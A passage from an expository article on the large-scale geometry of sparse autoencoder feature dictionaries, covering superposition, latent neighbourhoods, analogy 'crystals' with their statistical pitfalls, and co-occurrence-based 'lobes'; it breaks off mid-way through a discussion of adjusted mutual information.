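# The large-scale geometry of sparse autoencoder feature dictionaries

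## What a feature dictionary is and what geometry was expected of it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can interpret. Each part is a direction in the space of the model's internal states, and the full set of directions is the SAE's dictionary. Most SAE researchers study these directions one at a time, to learn what text activates a direction or what the model does when someone amplifies it. The large-scale geometry of a dictionary is how all its directions are arranged, including which ones lie close together, what groups they form and how evenly they fill the space. A theory from 2022 led researchers to expect directions spread roughly evenly apart. The directions in dictionaries from 2023 and 2024 did not look evenly spread, and researchers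 disagree about why.

### From activations to a cloud of points

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A list of n activations is a vector, a point in n-dimensional space. In a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, each token has a running vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds its result to.

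The individual numbers in a language model's activations rarely have a simple meaning. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They instead used an SAE to find directions that combine many neurons.

An SAE works in two steps. Its encoder takes an activation vector x and computes one number for each of its m units, or latents:

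fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

ReLU turns negative values into zero, so latent i fires only when x extends far enough along the vector wᵢ to overcome the offset cᵢ. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector as a weighted sum,

x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ

where b is a constant vector and dᵢ is the decoder direction of latent i. The number m is the width of the dictionary, and it is usually much larger than n.

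Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained their SAEs to minimise the average over many tokens of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, weighted by λ, which discourages latent activity so that only a few latents fire on any one token. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, training could lower the penalty by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ to match, with no change in the reconstruction. Other SAEs penalise the number of latents that fire on a token, which researchers call L0. The average L0 is also the usual measure of how sparse an SAE is. Neither term of the loss refers to what a latent means or to the angle between two decoder directions, so any large-scale geometry is a by-product of training.

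Dictionaries vary widely in size. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a 512-neuron layer of a one-layer transformer. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 latents fired per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the widest dictionary, about 65% of the latents were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

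A decoder direction is a list of n numbers, so it lies in the same space as the activation vectors. Researchers usually rescale it to length one, which makes each latent a point on the unit sphere in n-dimensional space. The dictionary is the cloud of all these points. The cloud omits how often and how strongly each latent fires, and the encoder's rule for when it fires. A feature is a property that the model itself represents, and a latent may capture one feature, part of one or a mixture of several.

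The standard measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two directions. For vectors of length one, it equals their dot product. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

Two SAEs of different widths trained on the same activations give two clouds in the same space, so they can be compared directly. Such comparisons revealed feature splitting, in which one latent of a narrow dictionary is replaced by several more specific latents in a wider one. At a width of 512, Bricken and colleagues found a single latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. They found three at 4,096 and many more at 16,384. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a San Francisco latent in the 1-million-latent dictionary corresponds to two latents in the 4-million one and eleven in the 34-million one, all close to the original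 direction.

### The expectation of spread-out directions

The case for using SAEs rests on superposition, the idea that a model stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles, so if a model stores more than n features, some of their directions must overlap. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting interference, in which a readout along one feature's direction also picks up overlapping features that are active on the same input. If features are sparse, overlapping features are rarely active together, and a nonlinear step such as ReLU can suppress most of the small errors.

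*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed this happening in networks small enough to understand completely. Elhage, Hume and colleagues generated artificial inputs, varying how often each feature was zero, and trained a network to reconstruct them after passing them through a layer with fewer dimensions than features. When features were dense, the network kept only as many as the layer had dimensions, but when they were sparse, meaning zero most of the time, it stored more by letting their directions overlap.

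The arrangement was regular in the simplest case, where all features were independent, equally important and equally sparse. With 400 features and 30 dimensions, the feature directions formed opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons, with the separate shapes at right angles to one another. Elhage and colleagues compared this to the Thomson problem in physics, which is to find how electrons confined to a sphere arrange themselves as they repel each other. Because the features were interchangeable, which ones ended up next to each other was arbitrary.

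Correlated features behaved differently even in the toy networks. Features that tended to be active together took orthogonal directions when there was room. With less room, they moved side by side, because interference that raises a feature that is probably active anyway does less damage than interference that lowers it. With less room still, they merged into a single direction. Elhage and colleagues therefore predicted even spreading only for independent features, and they thought the neat shapes were probably in part peculiar to their toy model. Many researchers still pictured the features of real models as nearly orthogonal directions whose exact placement does not matter.

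### What random directions would look like

*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed study of whole-dictionary geometry, used SAEs including one with 16,384 latents and an average L0 of 41 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b. This small open-weight model from Google has a residual stream of 2,304 dimensions. Suppose the 16,384 directions were random.

If we rotate the space so that one direction lies along the first axis, its cosine with any other direction is that other direction's first coordinate. The squares of the 2,304 coordinates add up to one, and in a random direction all coordinates have the same distribution, so the average square is 1/2,304. The average cosine is zero, and its standard deviation is the square root of 1/2,304, which is 1/48 or about 0.02.

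In a space this large, cosines between random directions closely follow a bell curve, and the largest of 16,383 draws from a bell curve lies about four standard deviations above the mean. A feature's nearest neighbour among the 16,383 others would therefore be at a cosine of roughly 4/48, or 0.08, which is an angle of about 85 degrees. The closest of all 134 million pairs would reach only about 0.12.

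Deliberately spreading the directions out would barely lower this average. No arrangement of 16,384 directions in 2,304 dimensions can have a root-mean-square cosine below about 0.019, against 0.021 for random ones, so random directions are a fair stand-in for the simple superposition picture. Their weakness as a null model, the structureless baseline against which a pattern is judged, is that a dictionary can have much higher cosines than they do without being organised by meaning. If the directions were random but confined to 100 of the dimensions, the typical cosine would be 0.1 and the cosine between nearest neighbours would be nearly 0.4, even though the neighbours were unrelated in meaning. High cosines alone therefore show only that a dictionary does not fill its space evenly, and evidence of organisation by meaning has to come from which latents are neighbours.

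### Neighbourhoods of related latents

The first work on large dictionaries focused on which latents are neighbours. Bricken and colleagues pooled the directions from their three smallest dictionaries and plotted them in the plane with UMAP, an algorithm designed to keep near neighbours together. The base64 latents formed one tight cluster, the latents for Arabic script formed another, and so did the latents for many other specific contexts. They concluded that superposition in real models is denser and more structured than in the toy networks.

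The dictionaries of Claude 3 Sonnet showed the same pattern for more abstract subjects. *Scaling Monosemanticity* ranks the neighbours of a Golden Gate Bridge latent by cosine similarity. The closest include latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio, in San Francisco. Latents for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite National Park and Solano County are further away, and those for tourist attractions on other continents, such as the Médoc wine region and the Isle of Skye, are further still. Around a latent for immunology, one cluster concerns weakened immune systems, others concern specific diseases or vaccines, and a group well apart from the rest concerns immunity in the legal and social sense. In Anthropic's plain-language account of the work, a latent for inner conflict has neighbours for relationship breakups, conflicting allegiances, logical inconsistencies and the phrase "catch-22".

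Independent features in random positions would not produce neighbourhoods like these. The evidence is still informal, because the detailed tours cover only three neighbourhoods among millions of latents, and people judged relatedness by reading descriptions. The tours show that related latents can lie close together, but not how much of a dictionary is organised this way or how the neighbourhoods fit together at a larger scale.

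The maps are a poor guide to that larger scale. UMAP and the related method t-SNE prioritise near neighbours over long distances. *SQuadMDS* (2022) reports that the overall layout of their maps tends to reflect the starting positions of the points, so two runs from different random starts are likely to look different. *Sailing in high-dimensional spaces* (2024) notes that clusters of very different extent can end up with the same area on the map, and *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) warns against interpreting the relative positions of clusters.

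Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that a t-SNE map with perfectly separated clusters can come from data with almost no separation. t-SNE converts each squared distance into an exponential weight and divides it by the sum of the weights around the same point. Adding a constant to all the squared distances multiplies every weight by the same factor, which the division cancels. Pushing the points apart this way until they are nearly equidistant therefore leaves the map unchanged. Starting from 200 exactly equidistant points, Bergam and colleagues changed the distances by no more than about 1% and obtained completely different maps.

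Dictionaries are close to this situation. The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine, so nearly all squared distances in the random Gemma-2-2b dictionary would fall within a few per cent of 2. Bergam and colleagues constructed their perturbations deliberately, so their result does not imply that a map of random directions would break up into islands. Their data with diluted clusters also kept the original order of neighbours, from nearest to farthest. A map can thus show correctly which latents are nearest to each other while greatly exaggerating how far apart the groups are. The Golden Gate Bridge ranking does not have this problem, because it uses cosines in the full space.

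### Mendel's argument and the replies

*SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (Mendel, 2024), a post written at Apollo Research in June, uses these observations to argue that superposition is not a complete account. Mendel imagines an ideal SAE that reconstructs activations perfectly and has a precise description in words for every feature. Someone explains the model's activation space to a second person by listing the features, saying that activations are weighted sums of feature directions, and adding that "any nearly orthogonal overcomplete basis will do" for those directions. The second person uses this explanation to build a copy, in which the same features are active on the same inputs but their positions are arbitrary. Mendel holds that the copy would contain less information than the original and be less useful to a model, so the explanation has left something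 out. Supplying the decoder matrix as well would fix the copy without explaining anything, since nobody understands what the matrix encodes.

Mendel's first piece of evidence is that the days of the week lie on a circle in language models, in calendar order. High cosines among the seven days would be unsurprising, but their order needs explaining. The second is the UMAP plots of feature directions, which should look like a random mess if descriptions of the features captured everything important. The third is feature splitting, which ties position to meaning across dictionaries. Mendel suspects that such structure is everywhere and that researchers have noticed the circles because a two-dimensional shape is easy to see.

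A co-author of the study that found the circles was more cautious. That team had grouped latents by cosine similarity and inspected the groups by eye, 500 of them for GPT-2 small and about 2,000 for Mistral 7B. Most did not look interesting, and in Mistral 7B only the days of the week and the months of the year clearly did. The co-author said that the method might be too limited, that the models or SAEs might be too small, or that some structure might not be obvious in the plots, but agreed that the picture of independent, nearly orthogonal features is wrong. These results are evidence against the claim that striking shapes are everywhere, but not against the existence of looser neighbourhoods. Joseph Bloom, who maintains a software library for SAEs, similarly said that a tree of broader and narrower topics is easy to find across a whole dictionary, while circles are probably local. Bloom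 also recovered the correct order of the days from the decoder directions of GPT-2 small's day-of-the-week latents alone, though much less clearly than from the activations that those latents reconstruct.

Another objection concerns Mendel's concession that a more sophisticated version of superposition might specify the correlations between features and leave the rest random. In a later review of the post, Scherlis called this "giving the entire game away", since the full set of correlations is nearly equivalent to the positions. This is true if the correlations are cosines between directions, because the complete table of cosines fixes a set of directions except for a rotation or reflection of the whole. It does not hold if they are statistics of which features fire together, because two features can fire together often and still have directions at right angles, as in the toy networks. Measurements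 are needed to determine how closely the two kinds of correlation agree in a real dictionary.

### Three possible origins

Mendel also gives a reason to be unsure what the clusters in a dictionary represent. In a space where the distance between two sentences matched their difference in meaning, sentences about blue boats would lie near other sentences about boats and near sentences about other blue things. This space would contain clusters only because the world and the data do, and a method that works like clustering would find them however the space was really organised. If SAE training is such a method, a neat dictionary is weak evidence that the model computes with the dictionary's entries.

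The San Francisco latents could be close together because people mention Alcatraz and the Golden Gate Bridge in the same articles. Bricken and colleagues had already pointed out that dictionary learning mixes properties of the data with properties of the model, and that correlations in the data can survive the model's processing. Training could also have given the two landmarks similar directions in the model because later layers use them in similar ways. Or the closeness could come from the SAE, whose width and sparsity penalty determine whether one broad region of activations gets a single latent or eleven neighbouring ones. Hindupur and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, make the strongest claim about this influence, arguing that the SAE "determines what can be seen at all". Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* makes a milder claim, that each latent captures only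 part of a curved structure that does exist in the model. The cosines in the finished dictionary do not separate the effects of text, model and SAE training.

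## Parallelograms and analogies among features

Neighbourhoods of related latents show which directions lie close together, but not whether the differences between those directions are meaningful. In word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word, some differences are meaningful. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a point close to "queen", so the vector from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the vector from "king" to "queen". Li and colleagues looked for analogies of this kind among the decoder directions of Gemma-2-2b's SAEs, in work posted in October 2024 and published in the journal *Entropy* in 2025.

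### The search for crystals

Li and colleagues use the name crystal for four directions whose shape reflects a relation in meaning. Directions a, b, c and d form a parallelogram when

b − a ≈ d − c

If a, b, c and d represent man, woman, king and queen, adding b − a turns male entities into female ones, and adding c − a turns commoners into royalty. In a trapezoid, b − a and d − c are parallel but differ in length, so only one of the two relations repeats.

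Four vectors need not form a parallelogram just because two attributes can be read from them. Quigley (2026), in *Exact Semantic Readout from Compressed Vector Representations*, considers four people: a published writer, an unpublished writer, a published non-writer and an unpublished non-writer. Suppose one linear function of their vectors gives exactly who writes, and another gives exactly who is published. If the space has only as many dimensions as these functions need, the vectors must form a parallelogram, but if it has an extra dimension, they need not. Language models have thousands of dimensions, so parallelograms in them need another explanation. Quigley attributes those in word embeddings to word co-occurrence statistics.

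The crystal search starts by subtracting every direction from every other. If the dictionary encodes "capital of" as a consistent step, differences such as Vienna − Austria and Bern − Switzerland are nearly the same vector and form a dense clump. Li and colleagues looked for clumps with K-means, an algorithm that sorts vectors into a preset number of groups. It assigns each vector to the nearest group centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Each group is a candidate relation, and any two differences in it give a candidate crystal.

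Running K-means on the raw difference vectors groups those that agree in both direction and length, which gives parallelograms. Rescaling every difference vector to length one first makes K-means group them by direction alone, so the groups also include trapezoids.

In a dictionary this choice matters less than it seems, because most pairs of unit-length directions are about equally far apart anyway. Unit length also makes exact parallelograms hard to form. Four points on a sphere that form a parallelogram must lie on a circle, and a parallelogram inside a circle is a rectangle. The cosines at its corners must then satisfy

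a·b + a·c = 1 + b·c

Unless b and c have a negative cosine with each other, the average of a's cosines with them must be at least 0.5. Nearest neighbours in the random Gemma-2-2b dictionary have a cosine of only about 0.08. Exact crystals are therefore possible only among features that are very close together, although approximate ones could exist elsewhere.

Li and colleagues report that their search over SAE directions "found mostly noise". Some of this noise may come from the arithmetic of differences. If a, b and c have equal length and are at right angles to one another, b − a and c − a have a cosine of 0.5 whatever the latents mean. Differences between two separate pairs of unrelated latents have a cosine near zero. K-means can therefore lower its error by grouping differences that share a latent, even though such a group contains no relation. K-means also assigns every vector to some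 group, so finding groups is not evidence of crystals.

Summaries of the work often leave out this negative result. IAIFI, an institute for AI and physics that supported the research, describes SAE features as forming parallelograms and trapezoids that tile into larger crystal-like structures. The study's abstract also lists crystals among the dictionary's structures. The journal article's conclusion is more careful than the preprint's, stating that removing irrelevant directions "may" reveal the crystals rather than that it does.

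### From latents to known word pairs

To find out why the search had failed, Li and colleagues examined the model's earliest layers, where many latents correspond to single tokens and lie close to the activations for those tokens. They then studied the activations directly instead of the dictionary, using pairs of words with a known relation, such as countries and their capitals. The clean shapes in their study come from these activations.

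Even for known pairs, the raw activations rarely formed parallelograms or trapezoids. Li and colleagues attribute this to what they call distractor features, which are properties unrelated to meaning that also change from one word to the next. At layer 0, the differences between paired words varied most along a direction that correlated with the difference in length between the words' last tokens. Other distractors had no clear interpretation.

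A toy case with two coordinates shows how much damage a distractor can do. Let the first coordinate of a difference encode "capital of" and the second the change in word length. Vientiane has five more letters than Laos, and Bern has seven fewer than Switzerland, so the two differences are (1, +5) and (1, −7). Their cosine is

(1 × 1 + 5 × (−7)) / (√26 × √50) = −34 / 36.06 ≈ −0.94

The relation is the same in both pairs, but the two differences point in nearly opposite directions. Without the second coordinate, both differences are 1, so their cosine is 1.

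The perfect score after the correction is partly automatic. On a line, any two positive numbers have a cosine of 1, so a weak, accidental step of 0.01 would match just as well. Any projection that removes most of the dimensions inflates cosines in the same way. In two dimensions, even random vectors have a typical cosine of about 0.7. A tidy shape in a two-dimensional plot is therefore convincing only if pairs with some other relation do not fit it when projected in the same way.

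### How linear discriminant analysis uses the labels

Li and colleagues removed the distractors with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a standard statistical method for finding directions that separate known groups. In their case each vector is the difference between two words, and each group is a relation. LDA computes the covariance between groups, B, which describes how the group averages differ, and the covariance within groups, W, which describes how members of the same group differ. It then looks for directions v that make the ratio

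vᵀBv / vᵀWv

as large as possible, and projects the data onto the best few.

Suppose the toy data also contain two singular-to-plural differences, (0, +1) for cat and cats and (0, +2) for box and boxes. The second coordinate, word length, varies within each group, and the two capital differences are 12 apart on it. The first coordinate is identical within each group but differs between the groups. LDA therefore keeps the first coordinate and discards word length, without anyone having to identify word length as the problem.

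After LDA, the differences in the country data formed much tighter clusters, and Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern came close to a trapezoid. Li and colleagues infer that distractors can hide crystals that are already present. But LDA is given the relation labels and is designed to make vectors with the same label agree, so some improvement is certain. With few enough pairs, LDA can make these vectors agree perfectly for any labels.

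Suppose the differences are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. This is typical when there are fewer of them than dimensions. A linear function can then take any chosen value on each vector, such as 1 on every vector labelled "capital of" and 0 on the rest. Along the corresponding direction, the groups separate completely, with no variation within them. Shuffling the labels doesn't change this. Quigley proves the general result that a linear function can exactly read out any property defined on a set of linearly independent vectors, however arbitrary the property.

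Li and colleagues used a collection of word pairs in which one country list has 197 entries. Eleven relations of that size would give 2,167 pairs, fewer than the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2b.

Overfitting can be severe even when data points outnumber dimensions. In one of Quigley's experiments, least-squares fits predicted 76 properties of 532 words from 300-dimensional word embeddings. The error is scaled so that 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than a constant guess. On the words used for fitting, the median error was 0.51 for the real embeddings and about 0.66 for random vectors, so even random vectors appeared informative. On words left out of the fit, the errors rose to 0.85 and 1.03, so the real embeddings kept a modest advantage over the random vectors, which did no better than a constant guess.

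The crystal result could be checked the same way, by fitting LDA on half of the country and capital pairs, seeing whether the other half fall into the same cluster, and then repeating the fit with shuffled labels. Li and colleagues report neither test. They do report that LDA separated the relations better at layer 12 than in early layers, as measured by the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. This is weak evidence that LDA found real structure, because every layer has the same number of pairs and dimensions, so overfitting alone should separate the relations about equally well at each layer. It does not show how much of the separation at layer 12 would hold for new pairs.

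Similar controls have cast doubt on a finding about a related kind of geometry. An earlier study used a variant of LDA to estimate directions for categories such as "animal" and "mammal" from a model's output vectors, which the model uses to score each possible next token. The direction from a broad category to a narrower one was at right angles to the broad category's direction, and sibling categories formed simplices, the higher-dimensional relatives of triangles. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the same code also produced right angles and simplices for made-up categories, each a list of about a hundred unrelated objects, even with the random output vectors of an untrained model. It attributes these results to the high dimension of the space and to a preliminary step called whitening, which rescales the space to equalise the variance in all directions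 and pushes most vectors towards right angles.

The original researchers responded in the discussion of *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense*, a shorter version of the critique, by pointing to a control with shuffled words. Shuffling also produced right angles, but they traced these to overlap, because every word in the narrow category was also in the broad one and so was used in both estimates. When they estimated each category from its own random 70% of the words, the right angles persisted for real categories and disappeared for shuffled ones. The original pattern was thus partly an artefact of estimation and partly reflected meaning, and separating the two required both shuffled labels and split data. No one has yet run an equivalent test on the crystals.

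### Analogies found without fitting the relation

Later experiments found analogies in activations without using the relation labels. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, built their projection from the weights of the model's attention heads, the transformer components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Previous research had found that some heads in Llama-2-7b copy the meaning of a word and others copy its exact tokens. A head's weights determine which part of an activation it passes on, so adding up these weights for 80 meaning-copying heads gives a matrix that mostly extracts meaning.

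Feucht and colleagues put each word after a fixed phrase such as "She travelled to", recorded the activation at the word's last token, and multiplied it by this matrix. They then computed Athens − Greece + China and checked whether the result was closer to Beijing than to any other word in the task. On analogies of this kind, the matrix raised accuracy from 47% to 80%. Summing the weights of all heads worked less well on most tasks, so the choice of heads mattered. Keeping only the 256 strongest of the matrix's 4,096 dimensions did not reduce accuracy.

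These results support the claim that irrelevant information obscures parallelograms in activations. They also show that which information is irrelevant depends on the analogy. Feucht and colleagues used the token-copying heads to obtain a second space that worked better for changes of spelling, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Participle analogies like this one depend on word form, which is irrelevant to analogies about capitals.

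Some relations cannot form parallelograms in any space. For example, "opposite of" maps possible to impossible and impossible to possible, so a single offset vector would have to equal both impossible − possible and possible − impossible, which is true only if the two words have identical vectors. Feucht and colleagues also had little success with many-to-one relations, such as a word to its first letter.

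Averaging is an even simpler way to suppress distractors. The average of the toy differences (1, +5) and (1, −7) is (1, −1), which preserves the relation and makes the change in length much smaller. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, built 32 axes this way, each the average difference between ten pairs of antonyms such as good and bad. They projected 360 words onto the axes in middle layers of two Llama models and compared the positions with ratings from a survey of 1,750 people. The correlations ranged from just above 0.3 to more than 0.8 across axes. The axes were not fitted to the ratings, so a step computed from a few pairs carried information about other words. This is close to the held-out test that the LDA result lacks.

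Some of the axes also lay close to one another, as some individual latents do. Their first three principal components accounted for more than 45% of their total variance in the smaller model and 33% in the larger, compared with about 9% if the axes had all been at right angles. When Kozlowski and Boutyline pushed the activation for a word along one axis, the model's judgements of that word also shifted on other axes, roughly in proportion to their cosines with the first.

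Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems*, did include a test with shuffled data. They gave six models prompts containing five example pairs, such as countries and capitals, followed by an unanswered query. They reduced the activations to 30 principal components, the directions of greatest variance, computed without relation labels. On each component, they predicted the answer's position as a constant plus a weighted sum of two other positions, those of the query and of the separator between query and answer. For the best three components, the average R², the share of variance that the prediction explains, was between 0.65 and 0.99, compared with at most 0.02 when the answers were shuffled.

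The contrast rules out chance, but it does not show that the models solve analogies by adding a constant vector. The weight on the query can take any value, whereas a parallelogram requires it to be exactly 1. The query and answer of the same example also sit at almost the same position in the prompt, so a component that tracked position would predict one from the other without encoding their relation. Shuffling the answers removes this positional link as well as the link in meaning. Lee and Vijayan also found that disturbing the best three components usually changed the model's answer, while disturbing the worst three seldom did. This implies that the models use the best three, though possibly for something other than vector arithmetic.

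### Why a dictionary could lack the parallelograms of its model

These three studies concern activations, and a parallelogram in activations need not appear in a dictionary. Suppose an SAE has latents for Austria, Switzerland and being a capital city. It can reconstruct Vienna as Austria plus capital city, and Bern as Switzerland plus capital city. The reconstructed activations for the two countries and their capitals then form an exact parallelogram. But the dictionary has no separate latents for Vienna and Bern, and the relation is a single latent, so a search through differences between latents would miss it.

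A wider dictionary might have separate latents for Vienna and Bern, since the sparsity penalty is smaller for one active latent than for two. Even then, rescaling decoder directions to length one would distort the parallelogram. If the original directions for Austria, Switzerland and "capital city" are at right angles and equally long, the steps from Austria to Vienna and from Switzerland to Bern have a cosine of about 0.85 after rescaling, instead of 1. Li and colleagues connect their crystals to meta-SAEs, which split latents into smaller parts. This decomposition might recover "capital city" from the two city latents.

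Older work on word embeddings gives some support to the idea that analogies can be obscured in a sparse code but preserved in the vectors rebuilt from it. *Word Equations* (2020) reports an experiment that replaced 300-dimensional word vectors with sparse codes, the lists of weights on a learned dictionary. Accuracy on a standard set of analogies was 88% with the original vectors. It was 50% with codes that had an average of 127 nonzero weights, but 83% with the vectors rebuilt from those codes. With only 20 nonzero weights, accuracy fell to 20% for the codes and 33% for the rebuilt vectors. These tests compared the weights assigned to each word, not the dictionary's directions, and they did not involve a language model.

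Direct tests on decoder directions remain scarce. *Empirical Insights into Feature Geometry* describes one that takes 20 pairs of latents with opposite meanings from SAEs at layers 10 and 20 of Gemma-2-2b and measures the cosine within each pair. This tests whether opposites point in opposite directions, but a test for crystals has to compare the difference vector of one pair with that of another. Latents for "hot" and "cold" could have a high cosine because both concern temperature, and their difference vector could still be parallel to that of another pair of opposites.

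## Functional lobes: features that fire together lie together

In the same work, Li and colleagues also looked for order on a much larger scale than crystals, which involve only four latents each. They divided a whole dictionary into groups of latents that fire in the same stretches of text, and checked whether each group occupies its own part of the space. They call these groups lobes, after the lobes of the brain. The groups match the geometry far better than chance, but the match is loose, and a single broad contrast between code and prose could account for much of it.

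The definition of an SAE does not guarantee that latents with similar decoder directions fire together. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that even when an SAE reconstructs every activation perfectly, two of its latents can share a decoder direction and never fire together, or have directions at right angles and always fire together. For example, one latent could add the vector d on weekday news and another could add the same d on weekend news. Or, if d₁ and d₂ are at right angles and every activation is a multiple of d₁ + d₂, two latents with these directions reconstruct it exactly and always fire together. Training discourages this second kind of pair, because a single latent pointing along d₁ + d₂ would give the same reconstruction more sparsely.

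### Counting co-occurrences

Li and colleagues used the 16,384-latent dictionary for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, with an average L0 of 41. They ran the model on 50,000 documents from The Pile, a public text collection that labels each document with its source. From each document they took one passage of up to 1,024 tokens and cut it into blocks of 256 tokens, for a total of at most 200,000 blocks. They counted a latent as firing if its activation exceeded 1, and two latents as co-occurring if both fired somewhere in the same block.

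The length of the block determines what co-occurrence measures. The 41 or so latents that fire on one token all describe that token in its context. Over a block of 256 tokens, co-occurrence mostly reflects subject and style. A latent for closing brackets and a latent for loop variables may never fire on the same token, but both will fire in most blocks of code.

### Five measures of affinity

Raw counts of shared blocks are biased towards latents that fire often, so Li and colleagues converted the counts into an affinity score for each pair of latents and compared five standard formulas for this score. For each pair, let m₁₁ be the number of blocks in which both latents fire, m₁₀ the number in which only the first fires, m₀₁ the number in which only the second fires, and m₀₀ the number in which neither fires. The first latent fires in n₁ of the N blocks and the second in n₂.

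Suppose one latent fires in 400 of 10,000 blocks and the other in 500. If they were unrelated, they would both fire in about 400 × 500 / 10,000 = 20 blocks. The table gives each measure for a pair that shares 200 blocks, an unrelated pair that shares 20, and a pair that shares none.

| Measure | Formula | 200 shared blocks | 20 shared blocks (chance) | No shared blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple matching | (m₁₁ + m₀₀) / N | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
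| Jaccard | m₁₁ / (m₁₁ + m₁₀ + m₀₁) | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Dice | 2m₁₁ / (n₁ + n₂) | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Overlap | m₁₁ / min(n₁, n₂) | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Phi | (m₁₁m₀₀ − m₁₀m₀₁) / √(n₁n₂(N − n₁)(N − n₂)) | 0.42 | 0 | −0.05 |

Simple matching counts blocks where neither latent fires as agreement. Most latents don't fire in most blocks, so almost any two rare latents get a high score, which is barely lower if they never fire in the same block. Jaccard and Dice leave out the blocks where neither fires. These two scores always rank pairs in the same order, since Dice equals 2J / (1 + J), which increases with the Jaccard score J.

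The overlap coefficient is high whenever one latent fires only in blocks where the other also fires. If one latent fires in 100 blocks and another fires in those 100 and 4,900 more, their overlap coefficient is 1, although an unrelated pair with the same frequencies would score 0.5.

Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two yes-or-no variables. In the example it is

(200 × 9,300 − 200 × 300) / √(400 × 500 × 9,600 × 9,500) ≈ 1.80 million / 4.27 million ≈ 0.42

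Phi is the only one of the five measures that is always zero for unrelated latents, however often they fire. But it cannot be high when two latents fire at very different frequencies. For example, the nested pair with overlap 1 has a phi of only 0.10. Grouping by phi therefore tends to favour latents that fire about equally often.

### From affinities to lobes

To turn the affinities into groups, Li and colleagues used spectral clustering. This method treats the latents as points in a network, with the affinity Aᵢⱼ as the strength of the link between latents i and j. It tries to cut the network into k parts so that the cut links are weak compared with the total strength of the links in each part. Finding the best cut exactly is impractical for thousands of points. The algorithm instead assigns each latent i a number yᵢ so that the sum over all pairs

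Σ Aᵢⱼ(yᵢ − yⱼ)²

is small while the numbers stay spread out. Strongly linked latents then receive similar numbers. The best assignments are eigenvectors of a matrix built from the affinities, the graph Laplacian. The algorithm takes the best k assignments, uses each latent's k numbers as its coordinates, and runs K-means on them.

In a small example with four latents, for brackets, equations, greetings and apologies, the affinity is 1 between brackets and equations, 1 between greetings and apologies, and 0.1 between every other pair. Giving all four latents the same number makes the sum zero but separates nothing. The assignment (1, 1, −1, −1) cuts only the four weak links and gives a sum of 4 × 0.1 × 2² = 1.6. The assignment (1, −1, 1, −1) cuts both strong links and two weak ones, and gives (2 × 1 + 2 × 0.1) × 2² = 8.8. The algorithm uses the split with the lower sum, which separates the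 technical latents from the conversational ones.

Spectral clustering returns as many groups as the researcher chooses, whether or not the network has that many natural parts, and it tends to avoid groups of very unequal size. The number of groups also depends on the method. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) used another procedure on a different dictionary and obtained 814 clusters.

### What the lobes contain

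With two lobes and phi as the affinity, one lobe is active on code and mathematics and the other on documents in ordinary English. The two are roughly equal in size, partly because of the method. With three lobes, the code and mathematics lobe remains, and the English lobe mostly splits into one for short text and dialogue and one for scientific papers. All five measures, even simple matching, produce a code and mathematics lobe.

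Li and colleagues chose these names by running 10,000 documents from The Pile through the model. For each block of text, they recorded which lobe had the largest share of its latents firing. They then counted how often each lobe ranked first in each type of document. The dialogue lobe, for instance, ranked first more often in chat comments and parliamentary proceedings.

The names thus describe the blocks in which a lobe is more active than the others. Many of a lobe's latents may have little to do with its name, because every latent has to go into some lobe, even those for common words that occur in all kinds of text. The lobes also depend on the corpus. A collection of novels and letters, for example, would have no blocks of code in which the code latents could fire together.

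On a t-SNE map of the decoder directions, latents in the same lobe mostly lie in the same region. The map cannot have created this agreement, because the lobes are computed only from which latents fire together. But t-SNE can exaggerate the gaps between lobes, so the strength of the match has to be measured in the full space.

### How well the lobes match the geometry

Li and colleagues measured the match in two ways. For the first, they ran spectral clustering again with the cosine between decoder directions as the affinity, which gives spatial clusters that owe nothing to co-occurrence. They then compared the spatial clusters with the lobes using mutual information, which measures how much a latent's group in one division reveals about its group in the other:

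I = Σ p(u, v) log [p(u, v) / (p(u)p(v))]

Here p(u, v) is the share of latents that belong to lobe u and spatial cluster v. Even unrelated divisions have a little mutual information by accident. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) subtracts the amount expected by chance, E, and rescales the result:

AMI = (I − E) / (H − E)

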